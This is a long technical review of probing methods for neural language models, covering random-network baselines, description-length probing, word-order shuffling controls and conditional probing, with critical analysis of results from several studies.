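Zhang and Bowman used LSTMs, the same type of recurrent network as ELMo, with two layers above the embeddings. In most of these networks, half of each layer processed the text forwards and half backwards. They trained the same architecture to predict neighbouring words, translate, reproduce its input or predict adjacent sentences. The untrained network kept its starting weights, which were drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1.

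The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, and its data came from the roughly 50,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences in the Penn Treebank. Zhang and Bowman also reported a word-conditional most-frequent-class baseline, which uses no vectors. It gives each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data, and gives all words outside the vocabulary a single shared tag.

The table compares the untrained network with a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, in percent of words tagged correctly:

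| Probe's training data | Commonest tag | Untrained, layers 0 / 1 / 2 | Trained, layers 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 / 93.7 / 90.5 | 90.6 / 96.7 / 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 / 90.5 / 85.0 | 90.2 / 96.0 / 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 / 74.5 / 68.7 | 89.7 / 94.8 / 94.3 |

At layer 0 with all the training data, probes on the trained and untrained embeddings both score about as well as a baseline that assigns each word its most common tag. The untrained embeddings are random vectors, so the probe must be memorizing a tag for each word, which is almost sufficient with this much data. The trained embeddings contain a lot of type-level information, but they improve the score by only 0.4 points because the probe has already seen nearly every common word with its tag.

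With 1% of the data (a few hundred sentences), trained embeddings are 10.6 points ahead of random embeddings. Many test words are missing from the probe's training data, and only trained embeddings place them near words the probe has seen. With a large dataset, the probe can memorize words, which can hide the type-level information in trained embeddings. The comparison with random embeddings is therefore much more informative when the probe has little data.

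The result for the untrained layer 1 is more surprising, because with all the data the probe beats the most-common-tag baseline by 3.8 points even though the layer's weights are random. A word's state in this layer also depends on the words around it, and Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe memorizes combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. For example, "love" after "to" is usually a verb, and a probe can learn this from any vector in which both words are recognizable. There are very many such combinations, which would explain why the score falls to 74.5% with 1% of the data, below the score for the untrained layer 0.

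Their second task supports this account. A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours, such as a verb that needs both a subject and an object, and the data contain 1,327 of them. Choosing the most common supertag for each word gives 71.6% accuracy. With all the data, the untrained layer 1 reached 85.4% and the trained one 93.0%, so random mixing alone provided almost two-thirds of the trained layer's gain over that baseline. Most of the rise in accuracy from layer 0 to layer 1 here needs no learning by the network, although researchers usually take such a rise as a sign that the model has started to use the context.

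### A layer ranking without any training

The untrained network also does better at layer 1 than at layer 2. With all the data, the difference in part-of-speech accuracy is 3.2 points, and a second random initialization gave almost the same result (93.8% at layer 1 and 90.3% at layer 2). Earlier work on translation models had consistently found the same order for parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman found it in all of their models except the bidirectional language models, whose two layers were about equal. They concluded that the order may come from the architecture rather than the training task.

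Ranking a trained model's layers by probe accuracy is weak evidence of where the model has learned to represent a concept. Even in an untrained network, each additional layer mixes in more distant words and makes the current word harder to identify. A concept that depends mostly on the current word will therefore seem to belong in the early layers.

Comparing each layer with its untrained counterpart seems to correct for this. For the bidirectional language model with all the data, the trained network scores higher than the untrained one by 0.4 points at layer 0, 3.0 at layer 1 and 6.4 at layer 2. Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same raw score, but by this measure training added about twice as much at layer 2 as at layer 1.

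As with selectivity, however, most of the change comes from the baseline. From layer 1 to layer 2, the untrained score falls by 3.2 points and the trained score rises by 0.2.

A trained layer can also score lower than the same layer in an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman trained autoencoders to reproduce the input sentence. One of them, trained without attention on 63 million sentences, scored 70.2% at layer 2, about 20 points less than the untrained network. With 1% of the data, layer 1 of the same autoencoder scored 80.6%, compared with 74.5% for the untrained network. It is more likely that training changed how easily a probe could read words from each layer than that it removed grammar from layer 2 and added it to layer 1.

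To test this idea directly, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from the state at a given position, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained network did better than every trained one. Its first layer was best for immediate neighbours, and its second layer tended to be better for more distant ones.

Probes on trained networks thus predicted tags better and neighbouring words worse. This is good evidence that their tagging accuracy depends on more than memorizing combinations of neighbours. It is weaker evidence about the role of the current word, which these probes did not have to predict and which is a more useful clue than its neighbours for most tags.

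These networks date from 2018 and have no residual stream, so their layer ranking should not be carried over to transformers.

### Random BERT-style models in 42 languages

In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) ran two untrained baselines on transformers. They probed multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, on 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, the probe predicts a grammatical feature of a target word in a sentence, such as its tense, case or gender. Each probe was a small MLP trained on 2,000 sentences, and its input was a weighted mix of the embedding layer and all 12 layers above it.

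Average accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Most frequent label | All weights random | Trained embeddings, random blocks | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 41.0 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 41.0 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 91.8 |

For mBERT, a probe on a fully random network scores 26.0 points higher than always guessing the most frequent label. Using trained embeddings adds another 6.5 points, and using trained blocks adds 16.9 more. The random network therefore accounts for more than half of the trained model's lead over the most frequent label. But that baseline ignores which word it is labelling, so it is much easier to beat than guessing the most common tag for each word.

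The 16.9-point gap is clear evidence that the trained blocks matter, but some of it may not concern grammar. The target words average 3.1 tokens in mBERT, and trained layers can combine a word's tokens while random layers mostly blur them. A word's ending often carries its case or tense, so a probe with access to the whole word has a considerable advantage.

Acs and colleagues conclude that random models rely mostly on word identity, for two reasons. First, masking or shuffling the surrounding words changed the random models' scores by less than a point, in an experiment discussed in the next section. Second, they report that the scores on random models match those on the embedding layer alone. Their figures support the second claim only loosely. mBERT's trained embeddings scored 80.0% alone but 73.5% when mixed with 12 random blocks, so the random blocks seem to have hindered the probe.

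mBERT's trained blocks gain 16.9 points over random blocks and 10.4 over the embeddings alone. Random blocks can lower a probe's score below what it gets from the embeddings, which makes the trained layers look better by comparison.

Because the probe reads all layers at once, the experiment cannot show where in the network the trained and random models part ways.

### A hundred random networks as a significance test

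*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper revised in 2026, does make the comparison layer by layer. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper proposes testing every finding about a trained network against the same analysis of many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

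Here B is the number of random networks. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If a study tests all 13 layers of BERT-Base, including layer 0, and applies a Bonferroni correction, a layer is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/13, or 1/260. Reaching that threshold takes at least 259 random networks.

In the first experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the average vector of each text at each layer of BERT-Base. The experiment used 1,000 texts and compared the trained model with 100 fully random copies. Probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none of their results were statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

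The random networks do well because the average of the layer-0 vectors in a text is a compressed record of how often each word occurs in it, even when the embeddings are random. A linear probe on that average gives each word a score and adds up the scores. It can therefore learn that "terrible" is negative and "wonderful" is positive, which is almost all it needs to classify most reviews.

The result shows that a score well above 50% in this set-up is not evidence of learned sentiment. BERT may still contain learned information about sentiment. An accuracy measured on 1,000 texts has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the comparison could miss a real but modest advantage.

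The second experiment used part-of-speech tags for the words in 500 sentences, again with 100 fully random networks. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as other studies have found, and all layers beat a majority baseline. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin. If the emergence layer is defined as the first layer that beats the baseline, it moves from the bottom of the network to the middle when random networks replace the majority baseline.

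*The Dead Salmons* warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. In the fully random copies, the embeddings are random too, so only word identity can survive, and the probe has to learn which tags go with which words from its own training labels.

The third experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the blocks. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the average vector over the tokens of their names. The probe's R² was about 0.45 at layer 0 and about 0.38 after the last random block. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

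A difference of this many standard deviations can still be small, because random networks of the same design give nearly identical scores. The comparison with random blocks also has the weakness seen in mBERT. A trained last layer with an R² of 0.42 would be many standard deviations above the random baseline of 0.38 and still be worse than the embeddings at layer 0. The trained score must also beat those embeddings to support a claim that the layers add to the model's knowledge of geography.

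Some of the 0.45 at layer 0 may not need trained embeddings. Names from the same region share pieces, such as "burg" or "ville", and a probe could learn where each piece tends to occur even if every token had a random vector. The experiment has no fully random version for this task, so it doesn't measure how much of the score comes from these shared pieces.

The paper lists other baselines, including partly trained checkpoints, networks with a single random block, and random rotations of the vectors at a layer. Random rotations are no use as a baseline for a linear probe, because they leave the distances and angles between vectors unchanged and the probe can rotate its weights to match. They are a sensible control for claims about single neurons.

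### Measuring effort with description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a different score because the gaps in accuracy between trained and random networks are small. The score is the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the vectors. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe makes the message short. The receiver does not have the probe, so the score must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

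In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

codelength = t · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(i)(labels in block i + 1), summed over i = 1, 2, …

Here t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p(i) is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent then roughly doubled at each step. A probe that needs many examples does badly on the early blocks, so its code is long. The code length therefore summarizes in one number the effect Zhang and Bowman saw when they cut the probe's data to 1%. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

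They compared the trained ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random orthonormal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, in the layers above. For parts of speech, with codelengths in thousands of bits, the results were:

| Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings | 91.3 | 483 | 462 |
| Random layer 1 | 95.7 | 273 | 294 |
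| Random layer 2 | 95.7 | 273 | 294 |
| Trained layer 1 | 97.8 | 209 | 192 |
| Trained layer 2 | 97.5 | 252 | 216 |

The variational code averages 0.10 bits per word for the trained layer 1 and 0.13 for the random one, over about 2 million words. A code that gave all 48 tags equal probability would take 5.6 bits per word.

Voita and Titov say that description length separates trained from random networks much better than accuracy does. For parts of speech, whether it does depends on how one expresses the difference. At layer 1, the random network's variational code is 31% longer than the trained network's and its online code is 53% longer, but its error rate is nearly double, at 4.3% compared with 2.2%. Relative to the embeddings, the random layer achieves 77% of the trained layer's reduction in variational code length and 62% of its reduction in online code length, compared with 68% of its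 gain in accuracy.

Description length has a clearer advantage in stability. In the experiments with random labels, which used the same tagging task, accuracy ranked ELMo's layer 1 above layer 2 with one random seed for the probe and below it with another, while the codelengths always gave the same order. The two codes do disagree on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There, the variational code is slightly shorter for the random layer 2 than for the trained one, while the online code is clearly longer.

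The two random layers have identical codelengths, whereas Zhang and Bowman's untrained layer 2 was 3 points less accurate than layer 1. The networks, probes and embeddings all differ, but orthonormal matrices also distort their input less than ordinary random matrices do, since they cannot shrink some directions and stretch others. The ranking of an architecture's untrained layers therefore depends on how the random weights are chosen.

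Subtracting a baseline that is flat across layers cannot change which layer ranks first, so layer 1 keeps its lead. Training shortens the variational code by 64,000 bits at layer 1 and by 21,000 at layer 2. Zhang and Bowman's baseline falls with depth, so subtracting it favours layer 2. The untrained baseline therefore favours a different layer in each study, though both probed similar recurrent networks for the same concept.

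### Does the comparison understate what training added?

Acs and colleagues decided against random models as baselines because, they argue, probes on a random network rely on word identity, while a trained network offers more abstract information, so the two scores measure different things. If random layers also expose words more clearly than trained ones, the difference between the scores understates the effect of training.

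An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a probe scores 90% on a trained layer and 85% on its random counterpart, so that training seems to have added 5 points. All of the random layer's 85% comes from memorized words. But the trained layer has lost some detail about which word is present, and memorization could give only 75% there. The probe on the trained layer would then owe 15 points to something that training put there. In general,

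understatement = score from word identity in the random layer − score from word identity in the trained layer

Several results suggest that this difference is often positive. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network was the best at identifying neighbouring words, and Conneau and colleagues found in 2018 that untrained sentence encoders beat many trained ones at recovering which words a sentence contains. The high accuracy of Hewitt and Liang's partly random Proj0 on random tags also suggests this.

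In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's GPT-2 experiment, the linear probe memorized random tags better on the trained network than on the fully random one. Part of the gap of about 51 points between the two networks on real tags therefore reflects easier memorization, so the gap overstates what the model had learned about parts of speech.

Without further measurements, the direction of the error is unknown. *The Dead Salmons* treats the trained network's margin over the random one as the quantity of interest, and Acs and colleagues reject the baseline altogether. A middle course is to run the control task on both networks and report each layer's accuracy on real and random labels for each network. If a probe fits random labels better on the random network but real labels better on the trained one, the case for learned information is strong. If random labels are again easier to fit on the random network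 but the two networks tie on real labels, the result shows very little, because the random network's better access to words may be making up for everything it lacks.

Holding out test words also helps, because it removes most of the information a probe can use from a random network. With random embeddings and new test words, a layer-0 probe for "names an animal" has no useful information and should score 50%. Any higher score in the random blocks must come from neighbouring words. Trained embeddings under random blocks remain a demanding baseline, because the embedding of "goat" is still close to those of other animals.

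A small trained network is another possible baseline, and it avoids part of the objection because training has shaped its layers too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used one when probing a 70-billion-parameter model for signs that a prompt would lead it into an unusual mode of response. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which never produced such responses, reached 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. The paper attributes the small model's score to the prompts, which were more ambiguous when they led the larger model into the unusual mode.

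The emergence layer depends heavily on the baseline. The signal is present from layer 4 onward when compared with probes trained on shuffled labels, but the large model is barely ahead of the small one at layer 20 and gains a clear advantage, about 14 points, only at the plateau that starts at layer 36. According to the paper, part of this advantage may come from the larger model processing the same prompt in more detail. The larger model's vectors are also wider, which lets a linear probe memorize more, and a random-label control on both models would show how much that contributes.

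## What can a probe still read when the word order is shuffled?

A shuffled-input control scrambles the order of a text's words, or of its position signals, before running a probe on it. The vocabulary stays the same, so a probe that relies only on which words are present should do about as well as before, while a probe that relies on grammar should do worse.

In BERT's early layers, probes for two order-dependent patterns often gave the same answers after the words had changed places. They became reliably sensitive to the change only between about a third and two-thirds of the way up the network.

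### Five procedures under one name

Researchers disturb word order in at least five ways, and a good score means something different in each case.

| Procedure | What stays the same | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only the test sentences | Model, probe and words | The rule that the probe learned from normal text does not need the order |
| Shuffle training and test sentences | Model and words | A new probe can learn the task without the order |
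| Swap two words | Model, probe, words and most of the sentence | If the swap changes the correct label, the layer carries information about which word is where |
| Permute the position signals | Model and words | The same as for shuffled tokens, in a BERT-style model |
| Pretrain the model on shuffled text | Architecture, words and the probe's own data | The score does not require pretraining on normal word order |

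In a BERT-style model, attention gets word order only from the position vectors. Moving "dog" from the second place to the fifth therefore has the same effect as leaving it where it is and giving it the fifth position vector. In practice, permuting the position vectors also separates the pieces of words that were split into several tokens, whereas most studies shuffle whole words.

In a GPT-style model, shuffling the words differs from permuting the position signals because no position can attend to later ones. Shuffling changes which words "dog" can attend to, while permuting the position signals does not. The studies below move words or remove the position vectors, but none permutes the position signals.

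Layer 0 provides a useful reference point. In a model without position vectors, a word has the same layer-0 vector wherever it stands, so a probe on single words cannot lose anything there. The same is true of a probe that averages over all positions, even in a model that adds position vectors. Leaving out normalization, its input at layer 0 is

average = (1/T) · [ Σ e(w(i)) + Σ p(i) ], summed over i = 1, …, T

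where T is the number of tokens, e(w(i)) is the embedding of the i-th token and p(i) is the i-th position vector. Shuffling the tokens changes the order of the terms but not the two sums. If the labels stay the same, the gap between accuracy on normal and shuffled text therefore starts at zero, and the layer where it opens is a first estimate of where word order begins to help the probe.

### "Room to room" and "to room room"

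Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, probed BERT-base for an English pattern in which "to" links two copies of a noun, as in "day to day" or "face to face". For each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to separate true examples from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic", where "to" belongs to the verb. Each probe had at most 287 training examples per class, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

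No noun appeared in both the training and test sets. The study also kept at most 20 sentences per noun, so common phrases such as "day to day" could not dominate the data.

Nouns for times and body parts are especially common in the construction, though, and a probe can extend that tendency to nouns it hasn't seen. To measure this effect, Scivetti and Schneider trained a linear classifier on the nouns' GloVe vectors, which are word embeddings that ignore context, and it reached about 68% accuracy. Because training and test shared no nouns, their control task could hardly have scored above chance, so its near-chance accuracy is little evidence of the high selectivity they infer from it.

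On normal sentences, the probe passed 90% accuracy by layer 5. Scivetti and Schneider then reordered the words in the test set's true examples, without retraining the probe. None of the reordered sentences is an instance of the construction, so the correct answer is always "no".

| Order | Example | Layer by which the probe rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Go room to room removing … | – |
| Noun, noun, "to" | Go room room to removing … | 4 |
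| Noun, "to" | Go room to removing … | 4 |
| "To", noun, noun | Go to room room removing … | 7–8 |
| "To", noun | Go to room removing … | 7–8 |

In layers 1 to 3, the probe often still accepted the reordered phrases, though its accuracy varied a lot from layer to layer. Layer 9 gave the best results for all four orders.

The early errors show a less obvious reliance on words than the cases in earlier sections. The probe's input was the vector at "to", which is the same token in every example, so the token's identity can't help the probe. At layer 0, this vector differs between sentences only by its position. Any information about the nouns that it contains in the first layers must have come through attention. A position can therefore pick up the vocabulary around it before it carries reliable information about how the words are arranged.

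Scivetti and Schneider did not expect the difference between the two pairs of orders. They suggest that prepositions attend to the following word before they attend to the preceding one. When "to" comes last, the word after it is no longer a noun, which the probe could detect early. When "to" comes first, a noun still follows it, so the probe needs information about what comes before. Alternatively, they suggest that "go to room" sounds more like a real sentence than "go room room to", so the rejection at layer 4 may be a response to ungrammatical text in general.

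Two of the orders also remove a noun, so they don't keep the vocabulary constant. The missing noun probably matters little, since each gives results much like those from the order that keeps both nouns.

A probe biased towards "yes" could do well on the ordinary test set, which contains 1,409 true examples and only 72 lookalikes, but it would do badly on the reordered phrases. With a 90% threshold on normal text, BERT represents the construction by layer 5 of 12. If the probe must also reject all four wrong orders, the emergence layer rises to 7 or 8.

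### Swapping subject and object

Papadimitriou and colleagues made a smaller change, swapping only the subject and object of a clause. They searched annotated text for verbs with a noun on each side, required both nouns to be singular or both plural, and excluded nouns that were part of a compound. For example, "A girl raises her hand" becomes "A hand raises her girl". They trained the probes only on normal sentences.

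The two versions contain the same words, so the probes' high accuracy on both in the higher layers must come from more than the vocabulary.

In BERT, the average predictions for the same noun in its two roles diverged, but the paper doesn't identify a single layer where this happened. It reports that, for nouns in an unusual role, accurate information about subjecthood appears "only after the middle layers" of the 12-layer models.

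The results for GPT-2 are similar, but the swap is a weaker control there because each position only has access to itself and earlier words. The vector at "onion" can include information about the verb in "the chef chopped the onion", but not in "the onion chopped the chef", where the verb comes later. A probe could therefore separate the two uses by whether a verb comes before the noun. This shortcut does not exist in BERT, where every position has access to the whole sentence.

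English subjects usually come before objects, so a probe of either model could take another shortcut by labeling early nouns as subjects and late ones as objects without using any grammar. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by training and evaluating new probes on scrambled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places, so each word kept its approximate position. Accuracy stayed steady across the layers for nouns in their usual role but was close to chance for nouns in an unusual role.

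The paper concludes from the probe's near-chance score on scrambled sentences that approximate position is not enough to override what the words suggest. This is convincing for long sentences, but in a short clause, moving each noun two places can reverse their order, turning "Dogs chase cats" into "cats chase dogs". The scrambling therefore removes some of the information about position that it is supposed to preserve, and position may contribute more than the score suggests.

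### Shuffling the context in 42 languages

Both studies concern a single pattern in English. Acs and colleagues covered much more grammar. They perturbed the input to 247 probing tasks on features such as a word's case or tense, applying each perturbation to both the training and test sentences. For comparison, they trained a small character-level recurrent network on only the 2,000 training sentences of each task.

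Average accuracies in percent were:

| Input | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Context shuffled | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| Two words masked on each side | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Target word masked | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |

Shuffling costs mBERT only 5.8 points, so most of the score does not depend on word order. But shuffling removes most of what pretraining contributes. mBERT's lead over a network given only the probe's training sentences falls from 5.4 points on normal text to 1.2 on shuffled text, and XLM-RoBERTa's lead falls from 6.8 to 2.7. Shuffling barely affects networks with random weights.

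No target word appears in both training and test sentences, but the probe can still use word endings learned in training. In almost all tasks the probe used the vector at the word's last token, which is often a suffix that marks case or tense.

Comparing the full mBERT with its embedding layer (layer 0) gives a rough idea of what remains after shuffling. On normal text, the full model scores 10.4 points higher than layer 0 alone, and shuffling removes 5.8 of those points. The remaining 4.6 could come from the other words in the sentence, whatever their order. They could also come from the model combining the pieces of the target word, if the shuffle moves whole words and keeps their pieces together.

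Shuffling lowers probe performance about as much as hiding the two nearest words on each side, and the two perturbations tend to affect the same tasks. This suggests that shuffling lowers performance mostly by moving a word's immediate neighbours away from it. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models use the structure of the whole sentence for these features.

The effect of shuffling varies greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Shuffling has almost no effect on verbs, which usually carry their own endings, or on Uralic languages such as Finnish and Hungarian, which mark case with suffixes. The effect is largest for Hindi and Urdu, where case depends on a separate word after the noun.

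Acs and colleagues measured how much each position contributes by grouping the words into nine positions relative to the target and masking every combination of them, which took 512 experiments per task. A position's Shapley value is its average contribution across all combinations of the other positions. In mBERT, the target word accounts for 58.9% of the total on average, the words before it for 24.3% and the words after it for 16.7%. For Hindi nouns, about two-thirds of the information on case comes from the next word.

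These results don't show at which depth word order matters, because the probes use a weighted mix of all layers. Acs and colleagues tested single layers only on normal text, where probes of the lowest layers scored about 10 points below the mix and probes near the top scored about the same as it. The lower layers may therefore lack the information that depends on word order, but confirming this would require testing each layer on shuffled text.

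The description of the shuffle is also slightly unclear. According to the text, the target word stays fixed, but in the example it moves from ninth place to third.

### Models pretrained on shuffled text

In all these experiments, the model had been trained on normal text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, instead trained new copies of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer BERT-style model, on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled so that none kept its original place. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the normal text, and another on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so that the words in a sentence were unrelated.

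Probes then worked with normal sentences. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the last row uses no probe.

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing, MLP probe | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Dependency parsing, linear probe | 66.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Have two neighbouring words traded places? | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
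| Which word does the sentence contain? | 31.8 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Choice of singular or plural verb | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

The most surprising scores are in parsing. An MLP probe finds 79% of grammatical links in a model pretrained without any normal sentences, only 8 points fewer than in the normal model. But the probe does equally well on the model trained on random words, which could not have learned anything about which words go together. Much of the score must therefore come from the probe, which learned to parse from 39,832 annotated sentences and needed little more than the words and their positions.

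The tense result is easier to explain, since the other verbs in a sentence usually reveal the tense. Detecting a swap requires information about order, and on that task the shuffled model's accuracy is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the last row, the model has to give a higher probability to the correct form of a verb when another noun separates the verb from its subject. With no probe to learn the task, the difference between the two models grows to 32 points. On another of the three datasets of this kind, the models scored almost the same (68.7% and 68.1%), but scores varied widely between training runs. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests without trained probes reveal syntactic failures that probes miss.

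Probes also identify words from the final layer twice as accurately in the shuffled model as in the normal one. As with untrained networks, words that are easier to identify can hide some of the model's gaps in grammar. The sentence-level tests cover only the final layer, so they can't show at which layer a concept emerges.

### How much order survives the shuffle?

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that shuffled training text still contains clues to word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. From these pieces, a model can learn that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also have few possible orders, and some of their words often stay next to their original neighbours by chance.

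A third clue remains even when the shuffle comes after tokenization. Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so a word gives some information about how far away the end of the sentence is. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with very small models trained on randomly drawn words. The position vectors developed visible structure only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

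They also probed the final layer of the full-sized models with normal sentences. One probe predicted which of two words came first, and another predicted a word's position, with no vocabulary shared between training and test data.

| Model | Which word comes first? (%) | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on normal text | 80–82 | 0.68 |
| Pretrained on shuffled sentences | 65–72 | 0.60 |
| Pretrained without position vectors | 50–53 | 0.03 |

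Ravishankar and colleagues take this as evidence that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original word order. That is true for the sentence being processed, but the model receives each word's position as part of its input. The scores show that this signal survives to the final layer, not that the model has learned how English arranges its words. An untrained network with position vectors might pass the same tests.

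The other results are better evidence that the shuffled model represents local word order. It attends to neighbouring tokens from its first layer, and its parsing scores come closest to the normal model's for words that are next to each other. It falls further behind on tasks that depend more on who did what to whom. For instance, on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference where guessing gives 50%, it scores 55.7%, compared with 62.9% for the normal model.

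Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, which applied structural probes to the shuffled RoBERTa. A structural probe is a linear map trained to place words so that the squared distance between any two matches the number of grammatical links between them. Connecting the nearest words then gives a tree. The probes recovered between 8.4% and 9.3% of the correct links at every depth, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base.

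The relative difficulty of the relations also changed. Fixed expressions such as "as well as" were among the easiest for BERT but among the hardest for the shuffled model. In BERT, accuracy fell steadily with the distance between two words, while in the shuffled model distance made almost no difference. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the syntactic patterns they found in ordinary models disappear when models are pretrained without word order.

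A simple calculation suggests caution. A tree on n words has n − 1 links, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, so a random tree contains any given link with probability

(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n

Training sentences in the treebank average about 20 links, or 21 words, so random trees would score about 9.5%. The probes on the shuffled model therefore did no better than random trees, even at the bottom of the network, where the input includes position vectors. Many grammatical links join adjacent words, so a probe that found only the words' positions and connected neighbours should have done considerably better. Sinha and colleagues' linear parser, a different kind of probe, reached 57% on the same treebank.

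The loss of grammar alone is unlikely to explain such a low score. The structural probe may be badly suited to this model, or there may have been a technical problem, and a replication would help determine which. BERT-base also differs from this model in more than the word order of its training text, so the matching RoBERTa trained on normal text would be a better reference. The new ranking of the relations is weak evidence because overall accuracy is at the level of random trees.

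### Text unlike anything in training

A probe's accuracy can drop on shuffled text even if the probe did not use word order. The model learned from normal sentences, so a scrambled one may produce unusual vectors throughout the network. A probe trained on normal text could then fail on properties that have nothing to do with order.

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one pretrained on normal text and one on shuffled text. They trained the whole of each model on shuffled examples of a task, then tested it on normal ones. The model pretrained on shuffled text did better on three tasks. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model pretrained on normal text represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one does not transfer well to the other.

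Shuffling the probe's training data as well removes the mismatch between its training and test data, but the model still has to process text unlike what it was trained on. Running a second probe for a property that does not depend on word order, such as whether a noun names an animal, helps measure this effect. If that probe loses 10 points at layer 6 and the subjecthood probe loses 12, most of the second loss probably comes from the strange input. Swapping two words disturbs the text less, though automatic swaps also produce nonsense. Papadimitriou and colleagues avoid this problem by using naturally occurring sentences with unusual subjects and objects.

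### Concepts that do not depend on order

A probe for "names an animal" should stay accurate at every layer when the words are shuffled, whether it has memorized a list of animals or learned a general rule.

Some properties of a phrase also depend mostly on which words it contains. In Scivetti and Schneider's data, "day to day" expresses succession and "face to face" expresses juxtaposition. Succession usually goes with nouns for time or place, and juxtaposition with nouns for people or body parts. Probes for the two meanings did well even in the early layers, as one would expect for a distinction that depends largely on the nouns.

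Word order helps determine the subject of an English sentence, but a probe can still score well on shuffled text. "Onion the chopped chef the" has no subject, so the probe can only predict the role each noun had in the original sentence, and "chef" is a likely subject. A high score after shuffling therefore shows that the words make the role predictable, but not that the model ignores order on normal text. Testing that requires sentences in which nouns take unusual roles, such as "The onion chopped the chef."

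A high score on shuffled text can also mean different things in different languages. Finnish and Turkish mark subjects and objects largely with case endings and use word order mainly for emphasis. Shuffling a Finnish sentence leaves those endings on the words, so a probe for subjecthood could still score well by using the grammatical information they carry. In English, the same score would have to come from the roles the words typically play.

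## Does a concept move to later layers once the embedding layer's share is removed?

Whether a concept moves to later layers depends on how the embedding layer's share is removed. Subtracting the layer-0 score from every layer lowers the whole curve by the same amount, so the peak doesn't move. Conditional probing, which gives one probe both layer 0 and a higher layer, can move the peak. In seven BERT-style models, it put the peak for parts of speech 1.5 to 4 layers deeper on average. But when each layer is compared with the one below it, about three-quarters of the gains come in the first three layers.

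### Subtracting the layer-0 score

The simplest method trains one probe on layer 0 and another on layer ℓ, and takes the difference:

baselined score(ℓ) = score(ℓ) − score(0)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call subtracting the layer 0 score from a later layer's score baselined probing. Subtraction can change the layer at which a concept emerges only if emergence is defined by a threshold. The invented curve in the first section starts at 68% at layer 0 and passes 70% at layer 1. If the rule requires a lead of 10 points over layer 0, the concept emerges at layer 3, as it would with a plain threshold of 78%. Subtraction therefore amounts to setting a threshold for each concept based on its layer 0 score.

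A bigger problem is that the difference combines what a layer gains with what it loses. Suppose a layer represents the part of speech only where the word alone would mislead, as when "love", usually a verb, is used as a noun. Hewitt and colleagues point out that such a layer would score below layer 0, because most words are not ambiguous. Subtracting layer 0's score would then give the layer a negative score, even though it contains exactly the information that layer 0 lacks.

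### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues had expressed the comparison in terms of information a year earlier. If T is the label and R is the contextual vector of a word, they define

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

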